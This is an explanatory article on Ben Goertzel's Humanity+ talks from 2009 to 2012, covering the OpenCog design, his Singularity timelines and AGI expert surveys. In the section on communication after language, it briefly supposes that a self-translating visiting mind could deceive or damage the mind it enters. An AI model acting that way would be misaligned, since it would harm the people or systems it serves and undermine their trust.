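# Ben Goertzel's talks on AGI and the Singularity at Humanity+ conferences, 2009–2012

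## What were these talks, and what record of them survives?

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and former university teacher of mathematics and computer science. His main aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many domains at or above the human level. Between December 2009 and December 2012 he was scheduled to give seven talks at six conferences of Humanity+, a nonprofit that promotes transhumanism. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, for instance by living far longer. Goertzel sat on the Humanity+ board in these years and also led OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI, so he spoke both as an engineer reporting on a project and as an official addressing the movement's supporters.

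Most of the talks rest on a contrast between AGI and narrow AI, meaning a program competent at only one kind of task. In the abstract of a university lecture, *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2008) said that narrow AI had recently dominated the field, but that a growing number of researchers were returning to the field's original goal of human-level general intelligence. In an interview with Dambrot (2011), *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, he gave military scheduling, web search and chess as examples of narrow AI. Builders customise each of these systems for one precisely defined task in one precisely defined environment, whereas builders of AGI have to plan for a much broader set of tasks and environments.

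The other recurring term is the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence passes the human level and change becomes too fast to predict. A second nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), took its name from the idea and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI ran the annual Singularity Summits, and many of its researchers believed that an AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end humanity. Goertzel disagreed, although SIAI had helped fund his project.

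### Goertzel's place in the two organisations

Goertzel gives the fullest account of his dealings with SIAI in an October 2010 blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried on its website. SIAI and Goertzel's company Novamente LLC provided the seed money for OpenCog in 2008, and its first code came from Novamente's software. While SIAI was funding the project, Goertzel held the title of Director of Research there, but he wrote that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". An undated biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, says he oversaw the direction of the institute's research division. The biography probably describes the job on paper, and the post what he did in practice. Still, Goertzel was writing to explain a disagreement with SIAI, so he had some reason to understate his earlier ties to it. The introduction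 to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) still presents him as a former director of research at MIRI.

By Goertzel's account, relations cooled when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of SIAI to Michael Vassar. SIAI decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title and stayed on as an advisor. He does not date the change. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* still listed him as a director of research, which suggests that he gave up the post between that summit, in October 2009, and the blog post a year later. He did not break with SIAI. Dambrot's biographical note of June 2011 still lists him as an advisor, eight months after he had publicly attacked the institute's central claim. Vassar is listed in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+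 Board of Directors seats* (2010), and by October 2010 he was both the head of SIAI and a director of Humanity+, which Goertzel chaired.

Humanity+ itself was the new name of an older body, the World Transhumanist Association, whose board dated from 2001. Goertzel joined the board in January 2009, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009). The sources then disagree about his office, some calling him Chairman and others Vice Chairman, and it matters a little, because a reader may want to know whether the head of the organisation was speaking. The titles fit together if Goertzel held the chair for roughly a year in the middle of the period:

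- In January 2010 the IEET (2010) reported that four long-serving directors, the philosopher Nick Bostrom among them, were leaving the board, and that Goertzel would be its chair that year.
- He had not yet taken over by the Harvard conference in June. Scarlato (2010), in *Day 1 Afternoon of H+ Summit*, an eyewitness report, calls him Vice Chairman, and Gigantico's *H+ Summit @ Harvard* (2010), a post by a member of Humanity+, thanks David Orban as Chairman.
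- In the October 2010 post Goertzel calls himself Chair, and Dambrot calls him Chairman in June 2011.
- By December 2011 the Hong Kong press had him as vice-chairman again. The IEET (2012) confirms this for April 2012, naming the designer Natasha Vita-More as Chairman, and the IEET's *Consciousness and Thinking Machines* (2012) still has him as Vice Chair that July.

None of these sources gives the day of either handover. Goertzel later returned to the chair, as TWIML AI's *Ben Goertzel* records.

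### The seven talks

| Date | Conference | Title | Subject | Surviving record | Goertzel's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December 2009 | Humanity+ Summit, Irvine, California | Not known | AI | Advance speaker list | Board member |
| 12 June 2010 | H+ Summit, Harvard | "The Future History of Artificial General Intelligence" | Narrow AI, OpenCog, forecasts | Slides; two eyewitness reports | Vice Chairman |
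| 4 December 2010 | Humanity+ @ Caltech | "The Holy Trinity of 21st Century Biomedicine" | AI in research on ageing | Video | Chairman |
| 5 December 2010 | Humanity+ @ Caltech | "Building Better Minds" | A design for beneficial AGI | Programme; possibly a video of the whole session | Chairman |
| May 2011 | Humanity+ @ Parsons, New York | "Designing Minds and Worlds" | How a mind and its environment fit together | Video; interview of the following day | Chairman |
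| 3–4 December 2011 | Humanity+ @ Hong Kong | Not known | OpenCog and AGI | Video | Vice Chairman |
| 1–2 December 2012 | Humanity+ @ San Francisco (by Skype) | "What Will Come After Language?" | Communication after language | No video on Goertzel's list | Vice Chairman |

The videos in the table come from a list on Goertzel's website. He calls the list partial, so recordings of other talks may exist elsewhere. Its dates are not always reliable. It says the Caltech conference opened on 7 December 2010, two days after the conference had closed, and dates the Parsons meeting "May 14-14".

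The list includes only one of the two talks Goertzel was scheduled to give at the Caltech conference, whose theme was "Redefining Humanity in the Era of Radical Technological Change". The listed talk was on the Saturday, in a session on lengthening healthy life. The trinity in its title is genomics, AI and experimental evolution. Another speaker in the session, Gregory Benford, came from Genescient, a biopharmaceutical firm where Goertzel was chief technology officer. The list omits the Sunday talk, subtitled "A Path to, and Architecture for, Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence", which a reader interested in the safety of OpenCog would most want to hear. A video of that morning's AI session was posted on the streaming site Ustream soon afterwards, and it should have included Goertzel's talk.

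The New York talk survives in both a film and a commentary. The conference, "Transhumanism Meets Design", took place at the Parsons design school, and Goertzel (2012) posted the video sixteen months later in *Designing Minds & Worlds*. Dambrot, who interviewed Goertzel the day after the talk, summarises it as two questions: how to design a world, virtual or physical, that supports learning, growth and ethical behaviour, and how to design a mind that makes use of what its world offers. Goertzel's practical example was using OpenCog to control characters in virtual worlds.

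In the interview he argued against leaving the environment as a small matter to settle once the artificial mind is finished, because what goes on inside an AI system depends closely on its surroundings and tasks. The robots at his own laboratory in China cost $15,000 each, tended to fall over, and had to go back to France for repair, so the team kept them in a fenced-off, well-lit area with a few toys, most of them chosen because the robots could pick them up. That removed much of the richness that a small child learns from. Software simulators could handle a kitchen's chairs, pots and oven door, but not dirt on the floor or what happens to flour and sugar in the oven. These examples come from the interview and may not have been used on stage. Dambrot does recall one related point from the stage the day before, that virtual worlds of the time applied realistic physics to only some interactions.

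The Hong Kong conference was the first that Humanity+ held in Asia. The Kurzweil Library's *Humanity+ @ Hong Kong* (2011) announced the theme, "Living Forever", and three planned sessions at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. These were on life extension, "mind expansion" (cognitive science and Eastern ideas of a non-dualistic eternal life), and new kinds of mind, including AGI and mind uploading. Goertzel was both an organiser and a speaker. The South China Morning Post's *HK given secrets of eternal life* names him, Gino Yu, an associate professor at the university, and Kelly Larson, a yoga instructor, as the people trying to start a transhumanist community in the city. The article focused mostly on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and did not mention AGI, except to describe Goertzel as an expert on AI. A little over a hundred people attended. Goertzel was moving his base to Hong Kong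 at about this time. By July 2012 he was chief scientist of Aidyia Holdings, a financial prediction firm there, and he stayed in the city until 2020.

Goertzel's Harvard talk had the most witnesses, but later readers have to piece it together from the slides and two reports by people in the room. Humanity+ held the conference, whose theme was "Rise of the Citizen Scientist", in partnership with a student club, the Harvard College Future Society. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, well known for predicting the Singularity, was a keynote speaker. Humanity+ streamed the conference live, and Gigantico's post includes films of Kurzweil and one other speaker, but Goertzel's list has no film of his own talk.

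The longer report is a set of notes by Scarlato on the website of the IEET, where Goertzel was a fellow. According to the notes, Goertzel began with narrow AI and how he had used it to find genes that predict Parkinson's disease and to work out networks of genes involved in ageing. He then turned to OpenCog, showing a virtual dog that learned from rewards and a robot that used the same code to find its way around obstacles. The rest of the talk was a decade-by-decade forecast up to the 2040s. Scarlato typed the notes as the speakers talked and made some mistakes, calling Xiamen University "Xian" and once placing the conference in "Hartford". Scarlato also admits to having been distracted during part of the talk before Goertzel's. The notes are good evidence for the order and general content of Goertzel's talk, but weak evidence for its exact wording.

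The other account, in The New Atlantis (2010), a journal critical of transhumanism, is hostile. It dismisses most of the talk as boilerplate and reports only the end, where Goertzel said that AGI raised important ethical questions which might suit another talk, but that he had no time for them that day. The journal's blogger thought this was the first use of the word "ethics" at the conference and complained that nobody seemed to have time for the subject. This is somewhat unfair, since Scarlato's notes record the previous speaker, Itamar Arel, calling for a discussion of the moral implications of AGI before it arrives. When Goertzel described AIs far beyond human intelligence as scary but not bad, someone shouted that they might wipe people out like parasites. He answered that humans would still be part of them. Scarlato leaves out the heckling but reports the same belief, that people would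 be part of the machines and not their opponents. This is the best-attested statement of the talk, because both a sympathetic and an unsympathetic reporter recorded it.

Much less survives from Irvine. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Dec 5-6, 2009* (2009), an announcement from that October, lists Goertzel and another AGI developer, Peter Voss, as the speakers on artificial intelligence, and gives the venue as the premises of Eon Reality, a company that made 3D displays. It shows that the organisers expected Goertzel, but not that he spoke. The wiki diyhpl.us has a transcript of the opening session, in which Alex Lightman, the executive director of Humanity+, tells the audience to expect fifty speakers in two days. The wiki may also have a transcript of Goertzel, but none has been found, and it would need checking for errors, since the typist of the opening session wrote "Samuel Morris"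 for Samuel Morse. The closest substitute is "Pathways to Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence", a talk Goertzel gave two months earlier at SIAI's Singularity Summit in New York. It is on his video list, and The New Atlantis (2009) has notes on it.

The San Francisco conference of December 2012, "Writing the Future", was as much about literature as technology, and its main speakers included the novelists Kim Stanley Robinson and David Brin. Goertzel spoke by Skype about what might replace language, a subject that suited the conference. His list of videos continues to August 2013 but doesn't include the talk.

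## How was OpenCog supposed to become a general intelligence?

Goertzel summarized his design most compactly on one slide of his June 2010 Harvard talk. The slide lists five kinds of memory and pairs each with a method for learning or using its contents.

| Memory | What it holds | Method | What the method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Probabilistic logic networks (PLN) | Draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises |
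| Procedural | Skills, in the form of small programs | MOSES, a kind of evolutionary program learning | Breeds candidate programs and keeps those that work |
| Attentional | What matters at the moment | Economic attention networks | Shares out a limited budget of importance |
| Sensory | Sights, sounds and other input | A hierarchy of processing units | Detects small patterns and combines them into larger ones |
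| Episodic | Past events | An internal world simulation | Replays events and tries out possible ones |

MOSES starts from simple candidate programs, scores each on the task, identifies what the good ones have in common, and generates new candidates likely to share those features. The attention network works like an economy in which useful items in memory gain importance and idle ones lose it. The other methods spend their time on the most important items.

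Goertzel took the kinds of memory from cognitive psychology. In the interview after the Parsons talk, he told Dambrot that psychologists had good evidence that memory for skills and memory for facts rely on separate mechanisms with different response times. He thought neuroscientists did not yet know enough about how the brain implements these mechanisms to guide an AI designer.

### One shared memory

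All five methods work on a single store, the AtomSpace, which Goertzel described in a later podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 3*, a rough, uncorrected text). The AtomSpace is a network of nodes and links in the computer's working memory. One node might stand for "ball" and another for "toy", with a link between them meaning that balls are toys. A link can also join three or more nodes, so one link can express that the dog brought Ann the ball. Nodes and links have numbers for how probable something is and how much attention it deserves. When MOSES learns a program or a perceptual network recognises an object, the result goes into the same network, where the other methods can read and change it.

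Goertzel acknowledged that OpenCog resembled the "blackboard" systems of the 1980s, in which several programs posted partial results in a common workspace. He thought OpenCog differed because its methods mostly exchange probabilities and rewrite the store together in real time, instead of passing finished answers across a fixed boundary.

The idea goes back to Goertzel's work in the 1990s. He admired Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of simple agents but thought Minsky neglected the patterns that emerge from the society as a whole. His first attempt to build such a system, Webmind, ended when his company ran out of money in 2001. OpenCog also used cooperating parts but controlled them more tightly than Webmind had.

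### A deduction in PLN

PLN had a broader role than the other four methods. In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008) argued that reasoning, broadly understood, underlies all thought, including thought usually called intuitive or irrational. They wanted a system that would behave like an ordinary theorem prover when its premises were certain, handle guesswork when they were uncertain, and scale to billions of premises. They also wrote that PLN's practical application was "still at an early stage".

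In its simplest form, PLN attaches two numbers to a statement. Strength is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and confidence measures how firmly the evidence supports that estimate. If half of a coin's tosses land heads, the strength for heads might be 0.5 after either two tosses or two thousand, but confidence would be far higher after two thousand. A more elaborate form replaces the pair with a prediction about the estimate. For example, the system might give a 90% probability that its estimate will lie between 0.7 and 0.85 after fifty more observations.

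Deduction shows how the numbers combine. Imagine a virtual world of 1,000 objects, of which 300 are toys. A dog can carry 400 of the objects, including 270 of the toys. If 80% of the red objects are toys, what share of the red objects can the dog carry? Call the red objects A, the toys B and the things the dog can carry C. Then s_AB, the share of A that is also B, is 0.8, and s_BC is 0.9. The background probabilities are s_B = 0.3 and s_C = 0.4. The standard formula, as Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain*, gives it, is:

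s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

The part before the plus sign covers the red toys: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The rest covers red objects that are not toys, which make up 0.2 of the red objects. The dog can carry 130 of the 700 non-toys, or about 0.186, and 0.2 × 0.186 is about 0.037. The total is about 0.76.

Goertzel says that answer assumes A and C are independent within B, meaning that among toys, being red makes no difference to whether the dog can carry them. The algebra also requires A and C to be independent outside B, so that red non-toys are no easier or harder to carry than other non-toys.

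Without these assumptions, the premises allow a wide range of answers. Suppose 50 objects are red, 40 of them toys, and 30 toys in this world are too heavy for the dog. If all 30 are red and the ten red non-toys are also too heavy, the dog can carry only 20% of the red objects. If every heavy object is some other colour, it can carry all the red ones, even though the formula's inputs are the same in both cases.

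Goertzel admits that the assumption is crude. He offers an alternative he considers slightly less crude, which treats concepts as circles in a space of features and gives 0.72 for the same example. PLN also lets a designer substitute a better assumption where data supports one. The crudeness matters more in long arguments. When the background probabilities are poorly known, the confidence of a conclusion is roughly the product of the confidences of its premises, so ten premises at 0.9 each give a conclusion a confidence of about 0.35. A store with a billion premises also allows far more chains of inference than any computer could follow, so PLN needed help choosing which ones to try.

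### Cognitive synergy

Cognitive synergy is Goertzel's hypothesis that several learning methods sharing one memory can help each other past obstacles that would stop each one alone. In the podcast, he said that if PLN gets stuck, evolutionary learning can supply a new idea, or perception can supply a metaphor. If a vision system cannot tell what a video shows, reasoning can look for an analogy. Each method must therefore be able to access and partly interpret the others' unfinished work, which is why the AtomSpace does not keep their work separate.

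This is plausible, but a mistake by the vision system could become a premise for PLN, and communication between methods uses computing time that one good method might have used better. The open design also makes it harder to tell which part produced a success.

A fair test of the synergy hypothesis would give the same tasks and computing power to each method alone, to all the methods running separately, and to the joined system. The hypothesis would be weakened if the joined system did no better than its best single method, or if its advantage disappeared as the tasks became more varied. If one method reached broad competence on its own, that would be evidence against the stronger claim that general intelligence needs synergy, though synergy might still be useful.

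Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show that he had tried to formalise the idea using probability and category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. That makes the claim more precise but does not test it. *ActPC-Geom* (2025), a paper connected with OpenCog's successor, cites a 2016 conference paper by Goertzel and three colleagues on using attention to control the rapid growth in possible inferences. PLN needed this pairing with attention more than any other, but it is only one of many pairings.

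### The dog and the robot

The virtual dog and the Xiamen robot that Goertzel showed on video at Harvard ran on the same code, but according to Scarlato's notes, the robot needed additional code to recognise objects such as chairs. The dog's software could look up what an object was, because each object in the virtual world carries a label in its data.

Running one program in two different bodies was an engineering achievement. It showed that OpenCog's way of choosing actions did not depend on the details of one simulator. It is much weaker evidence of generality, because both videos showed a body moving around a small space and doing simple things. The dog and robot shared code, but the notes contain no record of the robot using anything the dog had learned. The virtual world also removed the need to recognise objects, which was one of the hardest problems in AI at the time. The notes do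 not record which of the five methods were running, how often the dog or robot failed, or how a simpler program would have done, so the videos do not test synergy. Readers can see more of the robots in *Singularity or Bust*, a 2012 documentary by Raj Dye that, according to Goertzel's website, covers his work in Xiamen with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis in 2009.

### A world made of blocks

By the Parsons talk in May 2011, Goertzel had come to a similar view of the dog. He told Dambrot that it had been useful for studying how an AI learns tricks by imitation and reward, "but it's limited". His team was moving to a game world modelled on Minecraft, where everything is made of small blocks. Dambrot recalls Goertzel discussing this world on stage the day before.

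The choice followed from the talk's thesis that designers must plan a mind and its world together. In a world of blocks, an AI can build a ladder, a tower or a statue, which gives it plenty to plan and learn with little difficulty in perception. Goertzel would have preferred a virtual preschool, which he thought the AI could probably handle, but simulating sand and Play-Doh took too much computing power. The block world's physics was also incomplete, so a tall, thin tower would not fall over. He expected the AI's skills to transfer fairly well to a robot with real wooden blocks, but was more doubtful about worlds quite unlike the human one. He told Dambrot that an AI living among the internet's documents, webcams and satellite data might need a different kind of mind from one modelled on human thinking.

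OpenCog's goals also made it depend on its surroundings. Goertzel said in the interview that two of its top-level goals were to discover new things in the world and to experience learning something new internally. Without them, it might satisfy its basic needs and then sit idle. The team measured novelty mathematically, as surprise, and also gave the system some reward when its expectations came true. Goertzel compared the combination to good music, which fulfils listeners' expectations in a way they did not quite foresee. A system with these goals would soon run out of surprises in a bare world.

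The block world was part of a two-year project at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, funded by the Hong Kong government and Novamente. The aim was to put an OpenCog character into a commercial game, where potentially millions of players would teach it. The project was still running when Goertzel spoke about OpenCog at the Hong Kong conference that December. His video list shows that he had given a talk elsewhere a month earlier called "OpenCog for Controlling Agents in a Minecraft-Like Environment". In late 2011, OpenCog was therefore a research prototype whose main test was controlling game characters.

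The interview also suggests how far OpenCog was from the scale Goertzel had in mind. His programmers were writing code for single machines with around 16 processors and had not yet written the code to join many machines into one system. With 1,000 machines, they would have to decide how to divide the knowledge among the machines and how PLN and MOSES would work once it was divided. Goertzel had just finished the first draft of a technical book, *Building Better Minds*. His Sunday talk at Caltech had the same title, so the book is probably the best guide to the architecture he presented there.

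### The artificial scientist

Game characters were meant to give OpenCog the common sense of a small child. The Harvard slides then propose combining this childlike AGI with narrow programs for science to make an artificial scientist. The AGI would supply understanding, and the programs would supply specialist skill. Scarlato's notes describe an artificial scientist that could operate biological instruments and read research papers.

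*AIs, Superflies, and the Path to Immortality* (Goertzel, 2010), an essay published two months after the Harvard talk, explains why he thought biology needed an artificial biologist. He argued that human brains evolved to follow stories with a few characters, whereas ageing involves huge numbers of genes that affect one another. An artificial biologist, he thought, could take in all the biological knowledge online and see its patterns as directly as people see a face. Goertzel had no such system to show, so he offered narrow AI results from his bioinformatics company, Biomind.

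One slide credited Biomind with a 2005 predictor of Parkinson's disease that was "~100% accurate". The slide almost certainly refers to work by Smigrodzki, Goertzel and colleagues (2005), *Genetic algorithm for analysis of mutations in Parkinson's disease*. They bred rules that used mutations in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, to tell patients from healthy people. Their abstract reports several accurate rules from "a very small sample". Kirches (2009), in *Do mtDNA Mutations Participate in the Pathogenesis of Sporadic Parkinson's Disease?*, describes the probable source of the data, a study of brain tissue from six dead patients and six people of similar age without the disease. If so, "predictor" is too strong a word, since the rules sorted brains after death rather than forecasting who would fall ill.

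With only twelve brains, there is a serious risk that a rule will pick out the patients by luck. There are 924 ways to pick six out of twelve, so a rule that picked six at random would find the patients about once in 924 tries, and a program that breeds rules can easily try thousands. Smigrodzki and colleagues guarded against this by running their method on shuffled data and by repeatedly testing rules on a sample they had left out. Those were the right precautions, but only new patients could show whether the pattern was general, and the researchers call for further experiments in their abstract.

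Later evidence is mixed. The same laboratory group examined one promising stretch of a gene in eight more patients and eight controls, and the mutations there correctly classified 15 of the 16 people. Kirches warns that nearly all of these mutations were close to the method's detection limit. His own laboratory did not find the same hotspot in muscle from five patients, though muscle may differ from brain. *Parkinson's disease brain mitochondria have impaired respirasome assembly* (Arthur, Morton and colleagues, 2009) reports an average of 19.0 mutations in six patients' brains and 19.5 in those of six controls, with no pattern separating the groups. The technique only estimated each mutation's position, so it could have missed a subtle pattern. A later study, *Somatic mtDNA variation is an important component of Parkinson's disease*, did find more mutations in patients, in two brain regions,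 and called for replication. The review *Environmental and Genetic Variables Influencing Mitochondrial Health and Parkinson's Disease Penetrance* describes the reports as conflicting and says that researchers have not linked any specific rare variant to the disease. Mitochondrial mutations may well matter in Parkinson's, but these studies do not support a test that is nearly always right.

Biomind's other result came from Genescient's fruit flies. The geneticist Michael Rose began breeding them for long life in the 1970s, and by 2010 the longest-lived lines approached five times the normal lifespan. Selective breeding produced these long lifespans, and Biomind used narrow AI to study how active each gene was in the flies. In the essay Goertzel says the results support Rose's view that ageing comes from many interconnected genetic adaptations to different stages of life rather than one master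 mechanism. But he also says the results "have not yet been published", and he doesn't say how many flies or genes were studied. Rejuve Biotech's undated project page, *Methuselah Flies Project*, describes later AI work with Genescient on the same flies, and gives lifespans of 30 days for ordinary flies and 150 for the longest-lived.

The essay is also a guide to Goertzel's Saturday talk at Caltech on genomics, AI and experimental evolution. It describes a cycle in which AI analyses the genes of specially bred flies, and the analysis suggests what to breed for next. Robots could in principle run the whole cycle, but an expert still had to choose how to select the flies.

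These results did not use OpenCog. As late as May 2011, Goertzel told Dambrot that he would like to bring its reasoning into the genetics work over the next couple of years. The Biomind results showed that narrow AI could be useful in biology, which few people doubted, but not whether a childlike AGI could be built and joined to such a system.

### Hyperon and the rise of neural networks

Goertzel and his colleagues later rebuilt the system as OpenCog Hyperon, described in a 2023 preprint. Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and PLN but has a new programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in the AtomSpace alongside the system's knowledge, so the system can inspect and rewrite its own programs.

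Hyperon's recent literature is mostly theory and proposed components. In the 2024 paper, Goertzel compares PLN with Pei Wang's rival logic, NARS, and finds that the two often give similar results when background probabilities are very uncertain. He based this finding on rough analysis and small calculations, not on running a large reasoning system. *Intensional Inheritance Between Concepts* (2025) uses information theory to define one kind of relation between concepts, and *ActPC-Geom* aims to speed up a method of training neural networks that could work with symbolic reasoning. No Hyperon system appears to have shown broad abilities in results published in 2025 or 2026.

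The strongest AI systems are instead large neural networks, trained on enormous amounts of text, code and images. In the podcast, recorded when text written by neural networks soon became incoherent, Goertzel predicted that they would stop advancing once they had mastered sensory data, and that combinations of networks and logic would be very big within three or four years. He was partly right about combinations, since today's networks often use outside tools such as calculators and proof checkers. But the network still does most of the processing, and it acquired facts, skills and a good deal of reasoning ability through much the same kind of training, without a separate method for each kind of memory. Cognitive synergy might still improve such systems, but they became broadly capable without OpenCog's version of it.

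## What kind of Singularity did Goertzel expect, and when?

Of the seven talks, the one at Harvard in June 2010 has the most detailed surviving timeline:

- An AI toddler could arrive in two to three years with adequate funding, or within a decade without it.
- By 2020 there would be AI scientists and a more reflective "global brain", Goertzel's term for a network of people, narrow AI and AGI that thinks as one system.
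- By 2030 everything would be on one big network, with people plugged into it.
- In the 2040s would come the Singularity. Goertzel thought Kurzweil's date of 2045 was roughly right.

The 2020 items come from the slides. The rest come from Scarlato's notes, where the powerful artificial scientist has no date and will "eventually emerge". The early dates are consistent with each other only if the project got funding, because Goertzel meant to build the artificial scientist on top of the childlike AGI, which might not have been ready until 2020 without it.

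Kurzweil's dates came from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Goertzel described Kurzweil's method in a 2026 podcast debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Kurzweil plotted the growth of computing power, estimated that an ordinary machine would match a human brain by 2029, and assumed that software would catch up. He put the Singularity in 2045. Others in the field had similar dates in mind. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009) reports that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gave 2040 in a keynote at that year's AGI conference.

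### Growing with the machines

Goertzel expected people to grow along with the machines and become part of them, an idea that at least one listener at Harvard disliked. He also said that people could no more predict what a vastly smarter AI would do than a cockroach could predict which genes affect longevity. On that view, no one could describe life after the Singularity, though he could describe the network of 2030.

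Goertzel's San Francisco talk of December 2012 is his fullest statement of how minds might change. *What Will Come After Language?* (Goertzel, 2012) contains the notes he wrote beforehand, though he warned that he had phrased many things differently in the talk. He argued that human language breaks ideas into separate words and sentences, which suits a species that builds things out of parts. Two OpenCog systems would not need language, because one could send the other a piece of its network of nodes and links directly.

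Two minds organise their knowledge differently. If one system files a ball under "toys" and another under "things that roll", a fragment copied from the first would not fit into the second. In the late 1990s Goertzel proposed a solution called Psynese, in which both systems translate their ideas into the concepts of an agreed "standard reference mind". By 2012 he thought this "a fairly blunt instrument" and suggested instead that the message should be intelligent enough to translate itself. The first system would send its idea inside a small temporary mind, which would work out how the second system organises things and rebuild the idea to fit. An utterance would then be a mind with a particular focus, and a group of minds communicating this way would form a kind of global brain.

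This is fairly clear for two OpenCog systems but much less so for people. A human brain has no list of nodes and links that a visiting mind could read or edit, and the notes contain no proposal for getting around that. A visiting mind that can rearrange its host's knowledge could also deceive or damage the host. Goertzel did not claim to see far ahead. He compared himself to the cavemen who invented language. They might have foreseen that it would help them pass on knowledge, but they would not have foreseen Shakespeare, differential calculus or spam comments on YouTube.

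The merger would also take time, and on the Harvard timeline, people would have had about fifteen years between joining the network and the Singularity. But Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that an AGI would probably become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of reaching human level, and go far beyond that in another year or two. This is close to a hard takeoff, AI researchers' term for a rapid, self-driven rise from about human level to far above it. He reasoned that an AGI could make its software ten to a hundred times more efficient on its existing hardware, and then improve the manufacturing of its chips. The main obstacle he mentioned was the AGI's own caution about altering itself. He says he told Kurzweil at the time of the 2005 book that the gap between 2029 and 2045 was too long. If so, "roughly right" was generous to Kurzweil's date, and people would have much less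 time to adapt than the Harvard audience had reason to think.

### Ten years, if people really tried

Before Harvard, Goertzel had offered a much earlier date. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and at the Singularity Summit of October 2009 he said seven years were left. The New Atlantis noted that he had said it would take ten years if people really tried, and that he closed by appealing for money and C++ programmers.

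No one had built an AGI by the end of 2016. When Shapira suggested that he had been a decade early, Goertzel replied that humanity had not really tried until ChatGPT got the attention of the people who controlled the money. His prediction was already conditional on a real effort in 2009, when a sceptical reporter wrote the condition down. But Goertzel remembered the talk's title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", which is a more modest claim than a Singularity in ten years.

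A forecast that depends on a serious effort is hard to score, because if the effort never comes, the missed date does not show what the effort would have achieved. Goertzel could have made the claim testable by saying in advance how much money and how many people would count as really trying. His countdown from ten years to seven by 2009 is also hard to reconcile with the condition. If the ten years were to start when a serious effort started, there should still have been ten left in 2009.

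Computing power is another reason for doubt. If human-level AI needs roughly as much computing as a brain does, as Kurzweil assumed, then a large AI project in 2006 would have had to wait for better chips. Goertzel answers that people could have built better chips sooner too, had they tried. That is possible, but including the semiconductor industry makes the condition much more demanding. Shapira conceded only that a real effort might have saved a few years.

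By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in 2025, *AI 2027*, with many numbers that anyone could check later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on those numbers had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Nobody can do a similar calculation for "if we really tried", but a rough test will be possible. By Goertzel's account, the serious effort began after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the ten years should end in about 2032.

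### What other AGI researchers expected

Goertzel helped run two surveys of his colleagues in these years. He worked on the first with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and the risk researcher Seth Baum. According to Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, they adapted their questions from earlier studies of expert judgement, particularly one that asked climate scientists about the effects of aerosols.

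*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington. One milestone was passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that judges take it for a person. The median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance of this, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When respondents considered enormous extra funding, most moved their dates by only a few years. This counts against Goertzel's claim that effort was the main thing missing, at least as an account of what his colleagues believed. He knew the results when he spoke at Harvard, because *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) had summarised the survey in *h+ Magazine* four months earlier.

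For the second, simpler survey, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed participants two questions after the AGI-11 conference, including when AGI would arrive. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people replied, out of more than 200 who had registered. Nearly half chose "before 2030", and nearly 90% expected AGI before 2100. Respondents could define AGI as they liked, so people who gave the same answer may have had very different machines in mind.

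The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Fewer than 30 people chose "before 2030". The true share among 200 participants could be anywhere from about 15%, if everyone who didn't reply would have chosen a later date, to about 85%, if they would all have chosen "before 2030". A better response rate would not have fixed the selection bias, since people who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to attend a conference about building it. The surveys show that Goertzel's dates were fairly ordinary among AGI enthusiasts, but they are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

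### The forecasts against events

The table gives a score for each claim as of late 2026. Goertzel can be right about an outcome but wrong about when or how it happens.

| Forecast | Date | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity by 2016, if people really tried | Missed, but the condition was vague | Not by Goertzel's designs | No Singularity yet |
| AI toddler by 2012–13, with adequate funding | No fair score, since "adequate" had no figure | Same as below | Same as below |
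| AI toddler by about 2020, without it | Missed | Large neural networks, not a virtual or robot child | Partly achieved |
| AI scientists by 2020 | About six years early | Neural networks, without a childlike AGI | Achieved in mathematics |
| More reflective global brain by 2020 | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| People joined to one network by 2030 | Still open | Mostly phones so far, few brain implants | True only in a loose sense |
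| Singularity in about 2045 | Still open | Still open | Still open |

Goertzel's forecast of a toddler-level AI without funding is the fairest one to test, because he attached no condition to it. He said only that such an AI "could" arrive within a decade, but no AI of 2020 had anything like a small child's general ability to learn. Today's systems far exceed a toddler at language and mathematics, but most of their learning happens before anyone uses them, whereas a child learns all day.

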